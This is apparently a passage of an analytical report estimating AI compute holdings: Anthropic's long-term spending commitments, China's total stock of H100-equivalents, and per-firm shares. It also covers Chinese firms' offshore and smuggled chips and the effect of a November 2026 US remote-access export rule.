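Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November 2026 listed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A second amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). These sums far exceed the value of any AI developer's current chips, but they do not measure how much compute Anthropic can use today.

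Only $69.8 billion of the $895 billion, or 8%, is due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $39 billion a year in the third quarter, so the contracts imply that its yearly spending will rise by at least three-quarters. According to the later filing, about half of the total is due before the end of 2030, and the rest is due by 2045.

The total value of a long contract also includes many years of rent on the same chips. Renting one million H100-equivalents at $1.40 an hour each costs about $12 billion a year, so a five-year contract appears as a $61 billion commitment and a ten-year contract as $123 billion, for the same number of chips. Some of Anthropic's commitments also cover power and buildings, which last much longer than chips.

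Much of the capacity does not yet exist. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started. In the first half of the year, it spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment. Even if Anthropic had spent all of that on TPUs, it would have bought only about 107,000 H100-equivalents at Google's 2025 cost of about $4,500 each.

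Some of the promised capacity may never arrive. About $213.8 billion of the commitments depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits, or come from cancellable contracts. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the neocloud Lambda depends on Lambda securing a lease on its site. Nearly all of the $213.8 billion is due after September 2027, so it has little effect on how much compute Anthropic will have running in the next year.

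Until the sites are running, Anthropic's planned gigawatts also belong in a forecast of its user share, not in its current share. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a path for Anthropic from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. At the efficiency of Anthropic's 2025 fleet, 5 gigawatts would be about 4.3 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the spending-based estimate of what it was using in the third quarter of 2026. Newer chips would raise the 4.3 million figure.

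## Which firms own the AI compute of China?

Chinese firms owned roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a tenth of what American firms owned. Nobody has published a reliable breakdown by firm. Outsiders can trace only about a fifth of this compute to particular owners. Based on the traced chips, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu each own 3 to 5% of the total, though their true shares are probably larger.

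### The disputed total

According to Epoch AI's owner data, Chinese companies owned just over one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Nvidia's official sales account for about 400,000 of these, and Huawei's Ascend chips for most of the rest. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made, which may not be correct. The total also excludes smuggled chips, for which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of China's compute. Adding this estimate to the one million gives about 1.7 million, but the total would be closer to two million if smuggled chips made up a third of it.

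*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, covers more chip makers and estimates a total of 2.8 million, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This includes about one million that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad, much of it rented. Excluding that, the total is 1.8 million.

| Chips in China | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
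|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Total | 1.82 million | – |

The total would be 1.15 million if all three estimates were at the bottom of their intervals and 3.0 million if all were at the top. The three errors are unlikely to all be that large in the same direction, so a 90% interval for the total should be narrower.

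The demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also arrives at 2.8 million, but by counting workloads instead of chips. It estimates that China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other AI services need 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. If such chips are busy 55% of the time, China needs about 431,000 of them. Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. The article then assumes that only 20% of China's whole fleet is working at any moment:

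558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The 20% is largely a guess, and using 10% or 30% instead gives 5.6 million or 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to correct for idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle part of the time. The article's training budget of 298 million chip-hours a year equals 34,000 chips running continuously. Adding the 237,000 gives 271,000 chips at work at any moment, and dividing by 20% gives only 1.4 million.

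Chinese sources measure the national total in EFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ operations per second. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so one EFLOPS at that precision equals about 1,000 H100s. The market-research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's "intelligent computing power" at 725.3 EFLOPS in 2024, according to the journalist Gu Yekai (谷业凯). That equals about 733,000 H100s. IDC and Inspur forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025, or about 1.05 million H100s.

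China's National Data Administration has since published a much higher total for 2025 of 1,590 EFLOPS, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). If those are also 16-bit operations, the total is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million from ChinaTalk's chip count. Neither the IDC total nor the government's is broken down by owner.

Official figures are not always comparable with each other. The Henan provincial government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) reports growth from 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 to 788 EFLOPS six months later. IDC's figure for 2024 was already eight times the lower number, so the jump probably comes from a change in numerical precision or in what officials counted.

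| Estimate | Date | Figure | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, official sales | End of 2025 | – | Just over 1 million |
| Epoch AI, with smuggled chips | End of 2025 | – | 1.7–2 million |
| ChinaTalk, without compute abroad | About the end of 2025 | – | 1.8 million |
| IDC and Inspur | 2024 | 725 EFLOPS | 0.73 million |
| National Data Administration | End of 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | 1.6 million, if 16-bit |

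### Why one Chinese count put China ahead of the United States

A widely repeated claim gives China 39% of the world's intelligent computing power and the United States 31%. It comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry. The shares appear in CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2023), the 2023 edition of its yearly paper on computing power, and describe 2022. CAICT calculates them from shipments of AI servers, the machines that house accelerators:

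Intelligent computing power = sum over the past six years of (AI servers shipped × average speed of that year's AI servers)

CAICT counted 820,000 AI servers shipped in China over six years. It put their combined speed, converted to 32-bit operations, at 178.5 EFLOPS, out of 451 EFLOPS worldwide.

CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025), the successor to that paper, reverses the ranking and puts the United States ahead for 2023. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) had given China an even larger lead for 2020, based on shipments of accelerator chips instead of servers.

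| Year | China's share | American share |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 52% | 19% |
| 2022 | 39% | 31% |
| 2023 | 33% | 43% |

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) repeats the old claim even after the reversal. It uses 39% and 31% as evidence of China's strength but cites the 2021 edition, which gives 52% and 19%.

Even the 33% is far above the share that chip sales imply, probably because CAICT's "AI servers" include many weak machines. CAICT counted 330,000 AI servers shipped in China in 2023. With eight accelerators each, as is common in training servers, they would have held 2.6 million chips. But ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought only about 237,500 of Nvidia's A800s and H800s, its main products for China at the time, between the export rules of October 2022 and October 2023. Those would fill about 30,000 eight-chip servers. Most of the other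 300,000 servers must have had fewer chips or much less powerful ones.

Measuring compute by 32-bit speed can also overstate China's share. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H20 has about two-thirds of an H100's standard 32-bit speed but only 15% of its 8-bit speed. The H20 arrived too late to affect the 2022 and 2023 shares, but it would inflate later shares calculated this way.

### Which chips make up the stock

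US export controls determined which Nvidia chips Chinese firms could buy, so the model they bought depended largely on the year. Before October 2022 they could buy the A100, the flagship of the generation before the H100. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800, which were nearly as fast at arithmetic as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections between chips. After the United States banned those too in October 2023, Nvidia sold the H20 until further controls stopped its sale in April 2025.

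| Nvidia chip | Main period of sale in China | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020–2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | Late 2022–2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Late 2022–2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | Late 2023–April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

These figures are from ChinaTalk, which relied mostly on Epoch AI's data. H20s make up more than three-quarters of the chips but only half of the compute. The A100 figures are the least certain, because Nvidia sold that model worldwide and analysts have to guess China's share. Chinese firms also bought about 32,500 of AMD's MI308X chips, which are comparable to the H20 and add about 22,000 H100-equivalents of compute.

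Chinese-made chips now provide about twice as much compute as the legal imports, and Huawei makes more than three-quarters of it.

| Maker | Chips sold | H100-equivalents | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
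| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 |
| Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren | 62,000 | 12,100 | 0.20 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 |

China shifted quickly to Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered around one million chips to China. The gap in computing power was smaller, with Huawei's chips equivalent to roughly 67,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 150,000 if they were all H20s. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the leading source of AI compute in China.

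That ranking uses the speeds on Huawei's specification sheets. ChinaTalk warns that independent testers have not yet established how well the chips and their software perform in practice. Estimates of Huawei's output for 2025 also differ by a factor of four. If Huawei had sold half as many chips as ChinaTalk estimates, China's total would be lower by 350,000 H100-equivalents, or about a fifth.

### What an H20 is worth

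For most large Chinese buyers, the biggest source of confusion is the H20. Omdia estimated that Tencent bought about 230,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation in 2024, slightly more than its count of 224,000 for Meta. But Meta could buy H100s, and the only Hopper chip that Nvidia could then legally sell in China was the H20. An H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100, so it has about a seventh of the speed:

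230,000 × 296 ÷ 1,979 = about 34,000 H100-equivalents

Meta gained more than six times as much computing power as Tencent from slightly fewer chips, if all of Meta's were H100s or H200s and all of Tencent's were H20s. If a tenth of Tencent's chips were instead unrestricted models for data centres outside China, its total would rise to the equivalent of about 54,000 H100s.

The H20 is much stronger at running finished models, because memory bandwidth often limits that work. It reads memory at 4.0 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for the H100:

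230,000 × 4.0 ÷ 3.35 = about 275,000 H100s, measured by bandwidth

Tencent's purchase is therefore eight times as large by bandwidth as by peak speed. The measure also matters for China as a whole. By bandwidth, its 1.5 million H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s, as much as its entire stock of chips from all makers measured by peak speed. China therefore has much more capacity to serve users than its total in H100-equivalents suggests, though chips such as the H800 matter more for training.

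### How much each firm can be shown to hold

The table adds up the purchases and in-house chips that outsiders have linked to each firm. Nobody has published 90% intervals for these firms, so the ranges only show how the result changes under other plausible assumptions about the same chips. They don't account for unreported purchases.

| Holder | Traceable chips | Latest date | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of 1.82 million |
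|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 25,000 H800s; 470,000 T-Head chips | About 2025 | 95,000 | 25,000–95,000 | 5% |
| Tencent | 50,000 H800s; 230,000 H20s | 2024 | 84,000 | 84,000–104,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 20,000 H800s; 230,000 H20s; 20,000 Cambricon chips | 2024 | 60,000 | 60,000–79,000 | 3% |
| Baidu | 30,000 H800s; 200,000 Kunlun chips | About 2025 | 56,000 | 30,000–56,000 | 3% |
| State telecom operators | Nearly 15,000 AI servers | 2024 | 40,000 | 18,000–92,000 | 2% |
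| DeepSeek | About 60,000 Nvidia chips | January 2025 | 28,000 | 5,000–28,000 | 2% |
| Local-government and other public computing centres | 60 centres of at least 500 chips | 2023 | At least 10,000 | – | At least 1% |
| Huawei | No credible figure | – | – | – | – |
| Unassigned, including Huawei | – | End of 2025 | About 1.45 million | – | 79% |

The order of the first four firms is not reliable. Alibaba ranks first because the count of T-Head chips is recent, while the evidence on Tencent and ByteDance stops at 2024 and leaves out the H20s they bought in early 2025 and any Ascend chips.

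About 650,000 of the unassigned H100-equivalents are Huawei Ascends, and about 440,000 are smuggled Nvidia chips. Older A100s and A800s, H20s with unknown buyers and chips from smaller Chinese makers account for most of the rest. Many of these chips probably belong to firms already in the table.

CAICT estimates that the internet industry accounted for 52% of China's intelligent computing power in 2023, down from 53% a year earlier. Service companies came next, followed by government and telecoms. If internet companies still had 52% at the end of 2025, they held about 950,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the 295,000 traced to Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu. The traced total may therefore omit some of what these four own, and their share of China's stock could be anywhere from a sixth to nearly half. The upper end would require other internet companies to own very little,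 and the 52% is uncertain because CAICT defines AI servers broadly.

### Tencent and ByteDance

Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were Nvidia's two largest known Chinese customers in 2024. Omdia estimated that each bought about 230,000 Hopper chips. If they installed those chips in China, the two firms together received nearly half of the one million Nvidia chips legally delivered there that year. Epoch AI also names Alibaba as a large buyer, but there is no comparable public count for Alibaba or Baidu.

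The figures for 2023 come from Omdia's estimates of how many H100-class chips each firm received that year: 50,000 for Tencent, 30,000 for Baidu, 25,000 for Alibaba and 20,000 for ByteDance. Chinese buyers would mostly have received the H800. The total of 125,000 is slightly more than the 116,000 H800s that ChinaTalk estimates Nvidia sold to all Chinese customers, so at least one estimate must be too high, unless some chips went to sites abroad. Tencent's 50,000 H800s added more peak compute than the 230,000 chips it bought the following year.

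All four companies also own older Nvidia chips. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that they had together ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, about four-fifths of all the A800s sold in China. Those would add 32,000 H100-equivalents to their combined holdings. Nobody has published how the chips were split among the four, so the table doesn't assign them to any company.

ByteDance is probably the most underestimated of the four. It has bought Chinese chips as well as Nvidia's. The roughly 20,000 it reportedly got from Cambricon in 2024 add only about 5,000 H100-equivalents. Neither ByteDance nor Tencent has disclosed how many Huawei Ascend chips it owns. If the two companies had together bought 20% of Huawei's output, their combined total would double.

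### Alibaba and Baidu

Alibaba and Baidu design their own accelerators, as Google and Amazon do, but these chips provide far less compute. T-Head, Alibaba's chip company, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, or 70,500 H100-equivalents. Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip company, has sold about 200,000, or 25,800 H100-equivalents. Google's TPUs totaled 3.73 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, almost 40 times the combined total for the two Chinese companies' chips.

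The table assigns every T-Head chip to Alibaba and every Kunlun chip to Baidu, which probably overstates how many of these chips the two companies hold. Both makers can sell to other companies, and ChinaTalk counts chips sold without breaking them down by customer. If outside customers bought half of T-Head's chips, Alibaba's traceable total would fall from 95,000 to 60,000, about the same as ByteDance's.

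This evidence is still more recent than Omdia's, and it covers chips that export controls affect less directly. The table omits Alibaba's purchases of H20s, which could easily outweigh the T-Head chips it sold to others. An order as large as Tencent's in 2024 would have added 34,000 H100-equivalents.

### Huawei

Huawei makes more AI compute than any other Chinese company, but how much it owns is unclear. It sells Ascend chips to other firms, and also runs a cloud business and trains its own models.

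Keeping even a small share of the AI chips it makes would make Huawei one of the largest owners of AI compute in China. Each 10% of its output equals about 70,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the Chinese stock. If Huawei had kept 20%, it would have more compute than anyone has traced to Alibaba. It operates large sites of its own, including one at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

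### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's own papers describe two clusters. A 2024 paper describes Fire-Flyer 2, a system with 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek's parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, built before the export controls. The V3 model's technical report describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Together, the two clusters come to about 5,200 H100-equivalents.

The V3 report also says that the training run took 2.788 million H800-hours, which 2,048 chips would complete in 57 days. This figure covers only one model's final training run and leaves out earlier experiments, other models and the chips that serve users, though some commentators treated it as a measure of all the compute DeepSeek had. ChinaTalk's demand-side article adds 50% to the figure on the suspicion that Chinese developers understate their compute, but it offers no direct evidence that DeepSeek did.

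Outside claims are about five times as high. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips as well as the 10,000 A100s. Many people repeated this as 50,000 H100s, which SemiAnalysis had explicitly ruled out. Its estimate was about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s:

10,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 × 0.15 + 10,000 × 0.32 = about 28,000 H100-equivalents

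"Access" may also include rented chips, so even 28,000 could overstate how many DeepSeek owned. SemiAnalysis did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check its count. The 10,000 H100s are the most doubtful part because Nvidia could not legally sell that model in China.

DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips has grown since then. TechNode reported in December that Ascend 950s already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model (*DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026), so DeepSeek's compute is no longer all Nvidia. But the report does not establish how many Ascends DeepSeek uses or whether it owns them, so it gives no basis for updating the 28,000 figure.

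### State telecom operators

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, the three state-owned operators, are building AI clouds alongside their networks. CAICT expected them to buy nearly 15,000 AI servers in 2024. With eight accelerators in each, that would be about 120,000 chips. Their total compute depends on the model:

120,000 × 0.15 (H20) = 18,000 H100-equivalents
120,000 × 0.34 (Ascend 910B) = 40,000
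120,000 × 0.77 (Ascend 910C) = 92,000

CAICT does not break the purchases down by model, so the table assumes the chips were 910Bs, Huawei's main chip of 2024. On that assumption, the servers bought that year would give the three operators together about 2% of China's compute. CAICT's figure does not divide the servers among the three. The operators' purchases in 2025 could have raised their share considerably.

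### Local-government computing centres

Chinese cities have built "intelligent computing centres" to supply local companies, universities and research institutes with AI compute. CAICT counted 25 in operation in June 2023, with more than 20 under construction, and reports that the country had 60 by the end of the year. The count covers centres with at least 500 AI chips, so the 60 centres had at least 30,000 chips in total. If each chip was about as fast as an Ascend 910B, that is at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. The true figure is probably several times higher, since 500 is only the minimum for a centre to be counted. However, not all the centres belong to local governments.

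Ownership is often hard to establish because cities built many of the centres with technology companies. Huawei worked with Shenzhen and Wuhan, for example, and SenseTime and Inspur joined projects in other cities. A centre may have a municipal owner, a corporate operator and dozens of tenants. By 2023 the Xi'an centre had served 153 companies, universities and research institutions.

Many Chinese regions also have platforms that connect customers with several suppliers of compute. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) describes one run by INESA, a company owned by the city of Shanghai. The platform offers more than 18,000 PFLOPS from 15 providers, equal to about 18,000 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations. INESA may not own any of these machines.

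The centres' owners may get less computing from their chips than the same number would provide elsewhere. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study of how AI computing centres serve the economy, finds that use varies widely between centres and identifies those led by local governments or state-owned investment platforms as needing improvement. Small centres are also of little help in training the largest models, because CAICT considers a cluster of around 10,000 high-end chips necessary for that. They can still fine-tune smaller models or run finished ones.

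## How much compute do Chinese firms hold abroad or off the record?

ChinaTalk estimates that at the end of 2025, Chinese firms could use about one million H100-equivalents outside China, in addition to about 1.8 million inside the country. Smuggled chips made up a quarter to a third of the compute inside China. Nobody has published a breakdown of either group by firm, but ByteDance and Alibaba are the best-documented users of the capacity abroad.

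### Chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that Nvidia could not sell to it in China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that the controls did not apply to computing capacity provided through the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Tom's Hardware explains that a compliant third party had to own and manage the hardware.

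Chinese firms needed a licence to buy advanced chips through a foreign subsidiary, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance in May. A spokesperson said the requirement dated from 2023. But Quartz (2026) reports uncertainty about whether Chinese AI companies had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through units in countries such as Malaysia. Some of the compute abroad may therefore belong to Chinese firms rather than foreign cloud companies.

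Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Reports differ on which chips the companies use. The Irish Times describes many of the region's data centres as having high-end Nvidia products like those the big American companies use, while Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) mentions H20s. Nvidia's high-end Blackwell chip has about 17 times the peak speed of an H20.

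DayOne, a data-centre company based in Singapore, received 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters presumes is ByteDance, according to *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026). Revenue does not show how many chips the customer uses. SemiAnalysis reports that ByteDance also rents from Oracle, and that their largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, may reach the equivalent of about 250,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. At roughly 2.5 H100s each, that would be over 600,000 H100-equivalents, ten times the compute traced to ByteDance in China. This is the cluster's expected size, not a count of chips running at the end of 2025.

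*The New York Times* reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Megaspeed, the Singapore-based importer whose ownership is in doubt, also provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. If those 86,000 were the same mix of models that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) assumes for the missing 50,000, they come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. If all of Megaspeed's customers were also Chinese, it could account for almost a fifth of ChinaTalk's figure of one million.

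The total is very uncertain because cloud companies do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, puts the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is too high for the end of 2025. American firms had about 12 million running then, and the five largest American AI developers used half of them. That left about 6 million for search engines, advertising and recommendation systems, and all other cloud customers, including Chinese ones.

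### Which country gets the chips in an estimate

Pilz and colleagues classify clusters by location, so they count a cluster in Johor that a Chinese firm rents as Malaysian. Epoch AI would count it under its owner, and ChinaTalk includes it in its figure of 2.8 million for China.

Chips that a Chinese firm owns abroad through a subsidiary are easy to miss. Epoch AI's Chinese total covers only Huawei's output and chips designed for the Chinese market, so it would leave out any Blackwells that a subsidiary bought in Malaysia. Epoch AI would probably count those under "Other" owners.

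Adding ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million to the 17 million that American firms own would count some chips twice, because Chinese firms rent part of their compute from American companies. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips create a similar problem within the Chinese total, because they belong with the smuggled chips if they went to China but may belong with the rented ones if they are still in Southeast Asia.

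### How many chips smugglers brought into China

Two of the three main public estimates of smuggling build on the third, so the three are not fully independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk projected that figure to 2025, and Epoch AI based half of its model on the CNAS method. The table gives 90% intervals in brackets.

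| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled in 2025 | Two-year total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in computing power but only 23% higher in chips. Most of the gap comes from the assumed mix of chip models. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumed more of them were H100s.

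The CNAS method starts from the black market inside China:

Chips smuggled = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of the trade that goes through sellers

If 75 sellers each sell 1,500 chips a year and together handle 82% of the trade, the total is about 137,000 chips a year. The number of sellers is fairly well supported, since *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024. Sales per seller are much less certain, with a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and this explains most of the width of the intervals.

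Epoch AI also works from the other end of the route, using indictments and press investigations of chips that left the legal supply chain:

Compute smuggled = alleged diversions × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detected

The alleged diversions add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of that comes from two cases, Megaspeed and an indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Courts have not yet tested many of the allegations, and the Supermicro indictment explicitly identifies only $510 million of servers as having reached China.

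The detection rate affects the estimate even more. Suppose 170,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged total reached China. If investigators detected 25% of all smuggling, Epoch AI's central guess, the true total would be 680,000. At 80%, it would be about 210,000, and at 10%, it would be 1.7 million. Epoch AI has little direct evidence of the detection rate for chips and based its guess partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

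The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI combined the estimates, giving more weight to the diversion cases. The two ranges overlap, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are so wide that they would overlap even if one method were badly wrong.

Trade records provide better independent evidence. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference bought as much compute per dollar as the chips in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate covers only one route and may include some of the same chips as the known cases. It makes totals of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents plausible, but is not enough to determine which is right.

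### Who bought the smuggled chips

Much less is known about the buyers than about the sellers. Selling these chips is legal within China, so distributors advertise them and talk to journalists, but they rarely name their customers. According to CNAS, one broker handled servers containing 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, for a customer in China. According to Epoch AI, the customer was an electrical appliance company, and Nvidia's staff inspected the installation because the order was so large.

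Many orders were far smaller than the largest alleged diversions. One seller told *The New York Times* that companies typically bought 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. Orders of this size suit start-ups, universities and small cloud companies better than ByteDance or Alibaba, which need chips by the tens of thousands. But nobody has publicly traced most of the chips in the largest alleged diversions to a final user, so a large technology firm could have received many of them, directly or through a cloud company.

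### The rule of November 2026

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of the route through which Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips overseas. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security was mapping these rentals in August. The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

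Under the main requirement of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a significant volume of compute to a company that is headquartered in China or has an ultimate parent headquartered there. This applies wherever the data centre is. The agency will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

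"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits:

One H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
Threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 760 H100s, or 300 Blackwells

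The limit is tiny compared with the clusters that train leading models. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites, because the rule counts the combined capacity of data centres that share resources as a unified whole. Small, unconnected sites might stay below the limit, but they would be more useful for running finished models than for training large ones.

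Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator cannot import chips for a local customer and then freely rent them to a Chinese one.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. American companies are exempt from this part if the required reports are filed. The exemption would help Oracle ship chips to its own site in Malaysia, for example, but Oracle would still need a licence to rent a large cluster there to ByteDance for training.

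The remote-access requirement also has an exception for commercial recommender systems. ByteDance could keep using chips abroad to select videos for TikTok without a licence under that requirement, but would need one to train a large language model. A total for ByteDance's compute abroad is therefore a poor guide to how much the rule puts at risk, unless it is broken down by use.

### Effects on particular firms

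Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. If its pace depended only on compute, doubling that time would mean that about half of its compute was abroad. Research and data also affect the schedule, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips. The forecast does not apply if its suppliers obtain licences.

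Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 and to finish training it by the end of the year. The restrictions could delay the model to the first quarter of 2027 or later, but they can explain only part of any delay. The model was already late before they took effect, partly because American developers had made it harder to train on their models' answers.

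Within weeks, Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Chinese cloud companies and AI developers had tried to secure more Nvidia capacity overseas before the rule arrived, so their compute abroad may have peaked around the time the rule took effect.

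### ByteDance's share with and without compute abroad

Outsiders have traced about 60,000 H100-equivalents in China to ByteDance, or 3% of the 1.82 million there. Counting compute abroad adds one million H100-equivalents to the national total, so ByteDance's share rises only if it uses more than about 3% of that million. How much of the compute abroad ByteDance uses is unknown, so the table gives its national share under several assumptions.

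The 60,000 figure is probably too low, so the table also shows the result if ByteDance owns 200,000 in China. That is about a fifth of what Chinese internet companies would hold if CAICT's figure for their share still applied. The last column repeats the test for Alibaba.

| Compute abroad | ByteDance, 60,000 in China | ByteDance, 200,000 in China | Alibaba, 95,000 in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 3% | 11% | 5% |
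| Included, firm uses none of it | 2% | 7% | 3% |
| Included, firm uses 10% | 6% | 11% | 7% |
| Included, firm uses 25% | 11% | 16% | 12% |
| Included, firm uses 50% | 20% | 25% | 21% |

These are shares of the compute that Chinese firms can use, not of the compute they own, because foreign companies own much of the compute abroad. Given its reported contracts, ByteDance probably uses at least 10% of the compute that Chinese firms use abroad, and 25% or more is plausible. Its share of the total would then be between 6 and 16% in most cases, compared with 3 to 11% without the compute abroad.

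Counting this compute probably raises ByteDance's and Alibaba's shares by the most percentage points. Moonshot and Z.AI may gain more relative to their size, since nobody has traced a large amount of compute in China to either. The state telecom operators and local-government computing centres lose share if they use little compute abroad. For example, the operators' 40,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 2.2% of the total to 1.4%.

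Smuggled chips have a smaller effect on ByteDance's share unless it bought many of them. Leaving ChinaTalk's 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents out of the Chinese total would raise ByteDance's traced share from 3.3% to 4.4%. Keeping them in the total and assigning a tenth of them to ByteDance would raise it to 5.8%.

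## How wrong could the firm-level shares be?

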